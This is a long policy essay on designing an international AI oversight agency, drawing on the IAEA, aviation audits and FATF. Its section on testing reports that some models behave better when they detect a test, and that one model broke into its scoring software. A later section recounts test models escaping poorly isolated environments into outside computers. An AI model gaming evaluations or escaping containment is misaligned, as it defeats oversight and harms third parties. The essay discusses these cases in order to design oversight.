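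The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 gives outsiders a weaker role, because each company hires its own auditor and can replace it. Under dates agreed later, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check compliance themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

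### What a test can establish

A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. It is much harder to show that a model is not. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times to carry out a particular attack, and it fails every time. Its true success rate, p, could still be as high as the value at which 100 failures in a row would occur 5 per cent of the time:

**(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 per cent**

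At that rate, a criminal who ran the model 1,000 times could expect about 30 successes. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even if each attempt took eight hours, they could finish within a 30-day review by running 34 copies of the model at once.

Repeating tests only helps, however, if the testers use the model as skilfully as an attacker would. People can often improve a finished model's results by giving it more computing time, clearer instructions or extra software tools. Testers have weeks to find such improvements but an attacker has years, so a model that fails every test in March may pass one in September without further training. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single set of results, and describing early findings as provisional.

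Testers also have no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Nobody has set a figure for how much a model may help an amateur biologist, and developers define their own thresholds in different terms. Two institutes could therefore get identical results from a model and disagree about whether it was safe to release. Nguyen and colleagues also note that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a test becomes useless for ranking models once most of them get nearly full marks.

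A model may distort its own test results. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they detect signs of a test. This matters most for tests of deception, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that tried to see other models' answers by breaking into the software that scored its work. OpenAI concluded from this and similar episodes that it had to monitor an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) over a whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack.

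A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Independent researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI testers can similarly study records of ordinary use after release, though customers will already be using the model by then. Requiring models to reason in readable text, as Hassabis demands, would also help, as long as the text reflects how the model reaches its answer.

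### Standards and peer review at the IAEA

The IAEA's safety work is a closer precedent for testing models and reporting accidents than its safeguards are. Safeguards inspectors have to consider that a government may be lying to them, whereas safety staff can usually assume that a reactor's operator also wants to avoid an accident but may not know about a mistake already made abroad. Seokki Cha draws lessons for AI from the IAEA's safety work in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024).

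Regulators from member states help draft the IAEA's safety standards, and a government can invite the agency to review how well a nuclear plant meets them. A team of experts, mostly from other countries' plants and regulators, spends about three weeks at the plant, watches people work, and recommends changes. The team usually returns about a year and a half later to see what the operator has done. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, governments with nuclear power plants report on the plants' safety every three years and answer questions from the other parties, but the convention has no penalties.

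AI testing institutes could adopt this method fairly easily. Experts from Japan and Canada, for example, could spend three weeks at the British institute, repeat some of its tests, and publish their criticisms. They would need to see the institute's methods but not necessarily an unreleased model.

Peer review depends on governments acting on its findings. In 2007 an IAEA team suggested that Japan clarify the role of its nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator was still part of that ministry when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The government replaced it with an independent authority only after the accident.

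### The rule adopted after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away, and Swedish officials worked out that the source lay to the east. The Soviet government issued a short statement that evening.

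Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it took effect in October. If an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the government concerned must immediately notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply the data others need to protect their people. A companion treaty covers requests for emergency help.

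This duty is easy to accept because it applies only once a release has happened or looks likely. A government that stays silent also risks having the release detected by its neighbours' radiation monitors. No similar monitors exist for an AI model that breaks into a foreign computer. The evidence is in the developer's logs and perhaps in the victim's, and the victim may not recognise it. In 2026, AI companies often disclosed such cases only weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

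The notification convention also does not cover near misses, though reports of them can be more useful. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning went out. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency now run a system through which countries share reports of such events.

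### What counts as an AI incident

In October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published a definition of a "control incident" that could serve as a starting point (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Under this definition, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company suffers harm. If an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving, the event belongs to ordinary cybersecurity. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

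The agencies ask developers to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the cause, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. These practices are voluntary. The White House task force has called reporting a duty but had not specified how it would monitor compliance or penalize companies that don't report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force is considering mandatory reporting. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, it has 120 days from 4 October, or until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations.

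Candid reports carry a legal risk for the company that writes them. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed, and when the engineers knew, would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident. In November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report, according to a Bloomberg account in Shorouk News. But CNA, carrying a Reuters report of the same meeting, said the relief was meant for operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies, so it was unclear who would be covered.

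American aviation separates the people who collect reports from those who can punish. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it did not involve an accident or a crime. An international AI registry could fill NASA's role fairly naturally, because it would have no power to fine companies. It would still need national laws to protect what companies told it.

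### The scientists' letter of October 2026

In a letter on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing these models during development and testing, and keep a registry of serious security incidents that it would eventually open to the public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter followed several cases that year in which models being tested got out of poorly isolated environments and into other organisations' computers.

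The signatories want developers to initially keep new frontier models under independent oversight and on "air-gapped" computers, which have no connection to outside networks. They consider voluntary promises insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence.

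The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, from Lowyat.NET, quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that long-standing security standards could have prevented, but still thinks Congress could plausibly set up a reporting system. The dispute over causes matters a lot for predictions about AI but little for a registry, which would also cover ordinary failures such as a stuck valve or a misread instrument.

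Containment would also be easier to inspect than a model's abilities. An auditor can trace the cables out of a room, check who holds the keys and try to send a message out, without having to decide how much biological knowledge is too much. The standard would have to take into account that engineers cannot fully test how a model behaves on the internet while the model is cut off. They could use a realistic copy of the internet for early tests and connect the model later, in stages.

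The registry is a harder problem because most reports would have to come from companies in two countries. The United States and China have announced a direct channel for AI incidents, but that channel alone would not inform anyone else. Under the nuclear model, companies would report to their own governments, which would pass on whatever could affect other countries. Victims and independent researchers should also be able to file reports, because the registry would otherwise miss incidents that developers failed to notice or chose not to disclose.

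## Auditing governments and penalising breaches

A registry that gets its incident reports through governments depends on how closely those governments supervise their own companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would audit this supervision and certify countries. Each country would license and inspect its own developers. Members would refuse to trade AI products, or the chips needed to make them, with any uncertified country. The plan excludes AI that a government builds for its army or intelligence services.

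### From standards to trade bans

The organisation would work with national regulators to set minimum standards, which each country would write into law. Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence for each model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^24 FLOP. Before training, it would tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Anyone running a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third kind of licence. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

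The organisation's auditors would check whether a country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. They would not normally inspect companies. A country too small to have its own expert regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to punish offenders itself.

A country that passed its audit would get a certificate. Members' own laws would ban AI products from uncertified countries, including goods made using such AI, and could ban exports of specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

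Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Governments often hesitate to punish a breach because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule punishment would be the default, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its own law and risk losing its own certificate. But if a country with a major market left, others might follow, and Trager and colleagues accept that the bans might then become voluntary or disappear.

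The chip ban would be easier to enforce than the import ban, because customs officers can recognise chips but have no way to tell which country's AI helped to design a product such as a washing machine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The import ban would probably work best against companies that sell access to their models directly, because buyers know whose model they are using.

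### Aviation audits and flight limits

The design borrows from aviation, where ICAO has audited governments since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how this worked from 2022 to 2024. Auditors used 790 standard questions about eight parts of a country's safety oversight, from its aviation law to how it corrects known problems. They marked each answer satisfactory or not, and calculated a score:

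**Score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100**

The average score for 159 countries rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024. Scores for groundwork, such as laws, trained staff and technical guidance, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while those for licensing, surveillance and correcting problems rose by only about 4. Audits of governments' AI oversight might well find the same pattern, since a government can copy a licensing law much faster than it can train people to judge when a licence should be refused.

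Some countries also score lower on later audits. When ICAO compared successive audits, 50 scores had risen by an average of 21 points and 39 had fallen by an average of 15. Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, so the size of the audits' contribution is unknown.

ICAO can publish a bad score and arrange help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. Other governments impose the penalties, and may close their airports to the audited country's airlines.

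The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the best-known system of penalties. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a team of inspectors and a lawyer spends about a week with the foreign regulator and checks the same eight parts of its work. The team does not judge individual airlines. If the regulator falls short, its officials can propose corrections in a final round of talks. The FAA puts a country in Category 2 if it still fails in even one part. The country's airlines may then keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones.

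The FAA kept Mexico in Category 2 of its safety ratings from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, Mexican airlines could not open new US routes, and US airlines could not sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. The penalty is mild enough that the United States was willing to impose it on a neighbour and major trading partner. The AI equivalent would be to stop new chip deliveries to a country while letting it keep the chips it has.

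The FAA (2022) downgraded Russia's air safety rating in April 2022. But US airspace had been closed to Russian aircraft since March, so the downgrade does not show that the United States would penalise a great power whose flights it still wanted.

### The grey list and the black list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, audits how governments fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In a "mutual evaluation", experts from other governments first compare a country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations. They then visit the country and judge whether the laws achieve 11 outcomes, such as confiscating criminals' money. All the members discuss the experts' report. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it.

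A country on the grey list has promised to correct its failings by agreed dates, and FATF monitors its progress (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). FATF tells governments to apply extra checks to countries on the black list or, in the worst cases, countermeasures against them. In October 2025 the grey list had 20 names, including Monaco and Vietnam, and the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to a copy of the lists from Prabhu Bank (2025). In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

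FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Grey-listing hurts a country mainly because foreign banks and investors become more cautious about it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows to listed countries. According to The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted*, the average fall in the paper was 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, which for Malta would have meant about €247 million.

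*Do Warnings Change Behavior* found a smaller effect. It used several methods, including comparing money flows just before and after FATF announced a listing, and estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For Malta that would be €42 million to €85 million. Even the lower estimates are large enough to worry a finance minister. But both studies measure what listing costs a country, and neither shows that money laundering then fell.

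Critics complain that the lists fall mostly on weaker countries. FATF has listed some sizeable economies, including Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, the last of which came off the grey list in October 2025 (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, 2025). The largest powers have done better. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF did not list it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but Russia was on neither list in October 2025, despite Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist it.

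The American case alone does not prove favouritism, because weak results in one area do not usually lead to listing. But FATF's members decide by consensus, which makes it hard to list a country with powerful allies. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors. The problem would be worse for an AI agency, because the countries whose supervision matters most are the United States and China.

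### Audits of governments compared with direct inspection

Auditing governments costs an international agency much less than inspecting sites. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and related activities in three years, while the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 alone. ICAO (2025) lists between 14 and 29 auditors for each of six technical areas, and counts some of them more than once. But most of the cost moves to national regulators, which have to pay for the inspectors, testers and secure computers that the agency does not need.

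Audits are also less intrusive. Foreign officials would see a regulator's files and perhaps talk to its staff, but they would not need access to a company's model weights. Trager and colleagues consider this a main advantage over an IAEA for AI, whose inspectors might learn valuable secrets. Some secrets could still spread, because people who write good standards have to know how developers train the latest models. A government could recommend a standard without explaining the discovery behind it, but other governments would then have less reason to accept it.

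This discretion could let a government shield its own companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared inspections to safety checks on a lift, which are less convincing if the building's owner does them. A frontier developer may bring its home country tax revenue and military advantages, so the government has a reason to overlook a breach. The government could also take over a risky civilian project and call it military, which would put the project outside the certificate's scope.

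Even a well-regarded regulator can get too close to a company it oversees. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the model before the United States did. General audits of American oversight had not prevented the failure, but other regulators could act on their own judgement.

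An AI agency could reduce the risk that national regulators shield their own countries' developers by choosing some licences at random and repeating the regulator's checks. That might be enough for most countries, since they have few frontier developers to protect. Such checks would be a weak basis for trust between the United States and China, because each would expect the other to cheat for its leading companies. The agency would still need to inspect their largest data centres directly.

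### Steps after a proven breach

If auditors or inspectors proved a breach, governments could respond in several ways, from a request for an explanation to an attack.

| Step | What would happen | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The agency asks for an explanation and a visit | The agency's staff |
| Public finding | The agency declares a breach | Governments on its board |
| Loss of benefits | The country loses its certificate, votes or access to shared research | The agency's members |
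| Denial of chips and maintenance | Suppliers stop deliveries, repairs and software updates | Governments of chip-making countries |
| Sanctions | Other governments freeze assets or restrict wider trade | The UN Security Council, or a group of willing governments |
| Force | Other governments sabotage or bomb data centres | Governments with the means to do it |

The agency itself could impose only the mildest penalties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, for example, but Syria's declaration remained incomplete. The agency would have to persuade governments to impose anything much harsher.

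The response to a great power's breach may go no further than a public finding. Wasil and colleagues recount how, in August 2022, Russia halted American inspections under New START, a treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. In June the United States cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but inspectors could no longer check whether they did.

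Denying chips, as Belfield's proposed chip treaty would, works best against countries that import them. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could together cut off a buyer such as Saudi Arabia. Belfield would also let a government deny large numbers of chips to a single company that broke the rules, without penalising the rest of the country.

The same penalty has little force against China, which makes its own chips and is already barred by export controls from buying the ones suppliers would threaten to withhold. Suppliers could offer to resume sales if China accepted inspection, but the United States would then have to give up the lead that the controls are partly meant to preserve.

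Denying a country chips also works slowly, because the country keeps the chips it already has. If a tenth of them failed each year and it could not replace them, it would lose less than 1 per cent in the first month and still have more than half after six years. Denial can therefore make a country fall behind but cannot interrupt a training run.

### The time available to respond

Breakout time for AI is the time a country would need to finish a forbidden training run after it stopped complying. With 100,000 H100s already in place, a government that expelled inspectors could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. It could pass the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

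The 29-day figure assumes that the government has prepared its data and software in advance and that nothing goes wrong. Faults and further training would probably add weeks, but the government might also start in secret before expelling anyone. The IAEA's conversion times are similarly pessimistic, because inspectors cannot count on a cheat being unprepared.

The arithmetic can also be turned round to find how many chips a country could hold before others would be too late to stop it. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so:

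**largest safe number of chips = 2.9 million ÷ days others need to respond**

| Time others need to stop the run | Largest number of H100s that leaves enough time |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 413,000 |
| 1 month | 96,000 |
| 3 months | 32,000 |
| 6 months | 16,000 |
| 1 year | 7,900 |

The response time has to include noticing the breach, agreeing what to do, and waiting for the measure to work. Russia halted inspections about five months before the United States found it in breach. In that time, a country with 100,000 H100s could have finished five training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The IAEA's Board took much longer than five months to report Iran to the Security Council.

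Governments can react faster when each may act alone. Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt four days after a Russian airliner that had taken off there crashed in October 2015, without waiting for ICAO. But Britain only had to control its own flights, while governments enforcing an AI agreement would have to stop activity inside the country that had broken it.

A body that must debate before it acts would therefore have to settle most of its response in advance. Its charter could treat the expulsion of inspectors as a breach in itself and start penalties within days unless members voted to stop them. Trager and colleagues' compulsory trade laws would work similarly once a country lost its certificate. A failed sensor or a power cut might at first look like an expulsion and trigger automatic penalties by mistake. To reduce that risk, the charter could set a short deadline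 for restoring access, perhaps 48 hours, which would take only a small part of the month.

Even an immediate penalty may not stop the training run. A government that thinks the model will give it a decisive advantage might accept years of sanctions in exchange. The penalty would have to deter the government from starting the run, and the government would have to believe that others would still impose the penalty after the model existed.

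### Chips that others can switch off

Some proposals would lengthen breakout time by giving others control over chips before a crisis. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to an employer withholding income tax from wages, and compare fining a data centre or seizing its chips after a breach to collecting unpaid tax. They describe hardware that could shut down a large cluster remotely or automatically if it exceeded a limit.

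Offline licensing is a form of renewable permission that would need no internet connection. An authority would issue a digitally signed code for each chip, and the chip would slow down or stop when the code ran out. If a country expelled inspectors, the authority would stop issuing codes for that country's chips.

The codes would have to expire quickly. With monthly codes, 100,000 H100s could finish most or all of a 10^26 FLOP training run before the chips stopped, compared with at most about a quarter with weekly codes. The authority could instead license an amount of computation. If each code allowed a chip only 10^20 FLOP, the cluster would stop after 10^25 FLOP, or about three days of work.

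Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose permanently linking chips in small groups, with only slow connections outside each group. The owner could still use each group to answer customers' questions, but could not easily combine thousands of groups for one training run. This method needs no codes and gives nobody control of a switch, although it would become less effective if methods for training over slow connections improved.

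Older chips would have no locks, and a government that held newer ones would have time to attack theirs. It would probably practise on a few chips before it expelled anyone, so the locks might delay it less than their designers hoped.

The political objection may be harder to overcome, because few governments would let a rival switch off data centres that hospitals and banks also use. An authority could require several countries to agree before it withheld codes, but enforcement would then depend on debate again. A simpler way to keep control is to leave the chips in a country that others trust and rent out their computing power. The host could cut off a foreign customer within minutes. Renting would suit countries with little computing power of their own, though they would have to trust the host not to spy on them or cut them off over an unrelated dispute.

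### The case for and against threatening force

Some people think only a threat of force could deter a government close to building superintelligence. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks.

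Military force could work within a month, while sanctions and chip denial would probably take longer. An attacker might be able to stop a training run with few deaths by damaging a large data centre's transformers and cooling equipment, which would take months to replace. Supporters add that a clear threat may never have to be carried out, and that governments would be less likely to misjudge one another if they knew in advance which actions would provoke an attack. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone may consider even a serious risk of war the smaller danger.

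An attack on the data centre has to come before the training run is finished. Afterwards, the government can copy the weights onto a few drives and move them, and bombing the data centre would only limit how widely it could use the model. So the attacker would have to decide within weeks, probably on incomplete evidence, and might mistakenly bomb an innocent country whose government had refused inspectors for some other reason.

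Attacks on nuclear facilities have had mixed results. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. But after Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a much larger secret enrichment programme, which IAEA inspectors missed. The 2025 attacks on Iran damaged its enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to account for its uranium.

Threats of attack would be least credible against the countries with the most computing power. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a major data centre in either could start a nuclear war. Countries that are less risky to attack mostly import their chips, so suppliers could limit those countries' stocks long before anyone considered an attack.

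## Votes, money, staff and legitimacy

Most penalties for a breach would need governments to vote for them, so the founders of an AI agency would have to decide who votes and how much each vote counts. Governments argued over the same questions when they founded the IAEA. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of those negotiations, quotes Israel's complaint in 1956 that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

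### How the IAEA's Board votes

The IAEA's Statute divides the world into eight areas, such as Latin America and the Far East. Each year the outgoing Board names the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced member from each area that has none of the ten. Three areas currently need an added member, which brings the total to 13. These countries serve for one year, but the Board can name them again without limit. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two years, mostly by fixed quotas for each area, and they cannot stand for re-election immediately.

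Each Board member has one vote. Most decisions take a simple majority, which is 18 if all 35 members vote. Approving the budget and choosing the Director General each take two-thirds, or 24 votes, according to Wasil and colleagues. Twelve votes can therefore block a budget or a candidate, so the 13 advanced countries can block either if they act together. To pass anything, they need at least five elected members to join them. No country has a veto, and Russia and China both lost when they voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

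The advanced countries also have influence beyond their votes, because their diplomats stay on the Board year after year, while an elected member has two years to learn the issues.

### Two leading countries on a board of 35

The same rule would give the United States and China one vote each, or less than 6 per cent of the total between them. Epoch AI estimates that they have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power. The other eight "most advanced" places would go to countries that share the remaining tenth, and agreeing on which ones would be hard. In 1956 Egypt wanted any country that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. For AI, ranking countries by chips would produce a different list from ranking them by published research or by the quality of their best model.

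A proposal in an IAEA General Conference paper from the 1990s would have dropped the worldwide ranking and divided all the designated seats among the eight areas. That would suit AI better, because the United States and China are in different areas and so each would be sure of a seat, and nobody would have to decide which country ranked tenth.

A guaranteed seat would not stop other members from outvoting the two countries. The table compares some voting rules, assuming that the United States has 75 per cent of AI computing power, China has 15 per cent, and ten other countries have 1 per cent each.

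| Voting rule | US share of votes | China's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each on a board of 35 | 3% | 3% | Others can outvote both |
| In proportion to computing power | 75% | 15% | The United States decides everything |
| In proportion to the square root of computing power | 38% | 17% | The United States alone can block a two-thirds decision; China needs four allies |
| A majority that must include both countries | Depends on the board | Depends on the board | Each has a veto |

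The IAEA's formula works because nuclear capability is spread across 13 countries, so the advanced countries can protect their common interests without any of them having a veto. This is much harder with only two leading countries in AI. A rule that prevents either from being outvoted gives each a veto, and under any weaker rule one can join a majority against the other.

The founders could reduce the problem by putting fewer matters to a vote. IAEA inspectors do not ask the Board's permission for each routine visit. An AI agency's charter could likewise fix the inspection schedule and the first penalties, so a veto would apply mainly to changes to the rules.

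### Who should have a say

In June 2026 a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Foreign customers lost access, though their governments had no vote in the decision. Countries without frontier developers can argue that they share the dangers too, since a cyberattack or a new pathogen can cross any border. They can add that people exposed to a risk should have a say in how much of it others may take.

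An equal vote in an agency would not by itself have kept the two models available, because the United States would still have had authority over an American company. A duty to consult might have helped more. The charter could require a government to warn other members before ordering a worldwide withdrawal, or to explain the order within days if the danger is too urgent to warn them first.

Countries with little nuclear technology made similar arguments when the IAEA began. Mayhew reports that Burma feared a "monopoly" by a few countries on the Board. India's delegate warned that control by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

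The Non-Proliferation Treaty later created a more rigid inequality, because it recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and no other country can ever join them. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but they have no deadline and no inspector checks whether they are doing so. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, after India had tested nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

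Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that the inequality between nuclear powers and other countries existed before the treaty. A country without the bomb is also safer if its neighbours go without it, even if the five nuclear powers keep theirs. Most governments evidently accepted that reasoning, since nearly all of them joined. But an AI treaty that let the countries now leading in AI continue while stopping everyone else would cause the same resentment. Its drafters could avoid fixed classes of countries by applying the same limits to every large data centre. Inspectors would then spend most of their time in the United States and China.

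The leading countries have a serious argument against majority rule. If most members build no frontier models, they would lose little from a halt and might vote for one too easily. They might also vote to share a model that the developer's government considers too dangerous to release. A government that loses a vote on its own security still has to answer to its citizens for the result.

Critics of the UN in the United States also object that equal votes ignore how much each country pays. In written testimony to Congress, Schaefer (2026) points out that the United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, while countries that pay less than $40,000 have the same vote in the General Assembly. But paying more does not entitle a country to impose risks on others. It is harder to answer the practical objection that a leading country can leave if it loses an important vote, and that most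 of what the agency was supposed to inspect would leave with it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, agencies and commissions. He said some of them "undermine America's independence", according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*.

These claims are partly compatible because they concern different decisions. A simple majority could decide what governments must report about accidents, since every country needs that information. Changing the training limits could require the consent of both the United States and China. Neither country should vote on whether it has broken the rules, though both would probably resist this.

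The founders' choices may last a very long time. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but Mayhew finds that only 68 had formally accepted the change by 2025. Two-thirds of all members must accept it, and as more countries joined, the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120. Eight countries accepted the change between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, the remaining 52 acceptances would take another 52 years, even if no more countries joined the agency.

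Twelve IAEA members cannot stand for election to the Board of Governors because they belong to no area group and the existing groups do not have to admit them. Kazakhstan tried for three decades before the Far East group admitted it. An AI agency could avoid this by assigning every country to a group when it joins. It could also have its seat formula expire, perhaps after five years, but a government that liked the old formula could then threaten to let the agency lapse.

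### Which countries join first

An agency open to every country has the best claim to represent the people at risk from AI, but its members may take years to agree on anything. A small group could start sooner. The IAEA's founders combined the two approaches. The United States began drafting the Statute with seven other countries and sent the text to the Soviet Union in July 1955. A working group of 12 then revised it, and 86 countries met in the autumn of 1956 to adopt it.

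The working group included India and Brazil as well as the main nuclear powers. It enlarged the proposed board from 16 seats to 23 and adopted a slightly altered version of India's list of eight areas. When the larger conference opened, the group's members did not want to upset what they called the "delicate balance" between them. The small group largely set the terms, but some likely critics had helped to write them. Founders of an AI agency could likewise include several countries without frontier developers from the start.

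On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a US-led AI governance body with China as a member. He was answering a reporter's question about the summit, according to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Claims Journal reprint of a Bloomberg article. Lehane said the body could resemble the IAEA, and that governments might create it by linking the American testing centre with other countries' AI safety institutes. The article mentions no voting rule or inspection power. It also reports that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

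By early July, Altman had used the *Financial Times* to propose a US-led forum. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought it could oversee the leading laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quotes him as saying the forum would make AI available to countries and companies that "follow the rules". The post itself calls for a global approach "built on democratic values" and does not mention China.

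It is hard to see how one body could be led by the United States, rest on democratic values and include China as a full member. The IAEA is a poor precedent for American leadership, because the United States has one vote on its Board, like every other Board member. China might join for access to technology it cannot buy now, but it would have little reason to let its main rival decide whether China had followed the rules.

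### A UN body or a separate agency

The UN General Assembly could create an AI body by passing a resolution, without waiting for governments to ratify a treaty. Every UN member would have a voice in it from the first day. But the Assembly cannot oblige a country to admit inspectors, so the body could visit data centres only with the host's consent. Only the Security Council can impose that obligation, as it did on Iraq in 1991, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision.

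A UN body would also depend on the UN's money. According to the United Nations, members owed $2.8 billion in regular dues at one point in 2026, including $2.04 billion owed by the United States and $429 million by China. Secretary-General Guterres warned in January of "imminent financial collapse".

A separate agency like the IAEA needs its own treaty, but its inspectors can then have binding rights and its members can set its budget and pay scales. The treaty need not take long if governments want it. The IAEA's Statute took effect nine months after the conference that adopted it. The agency could still report to the UN every year, as the IAEA does. A separate agency seems clearly better for an inspectorate, though a UN body is good enough for a scientific panel that needs no right of entry.

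### Companies and the right of entry

Governments would sign the agreement, but private companies own most of the data centres and models. Each government would therefore have to pass laws requiring its companies to submit declarations, keep records and admit inspectors, and the government would answer to the agency if a company refused. The IAEA deals with private reactor owners in the same way.

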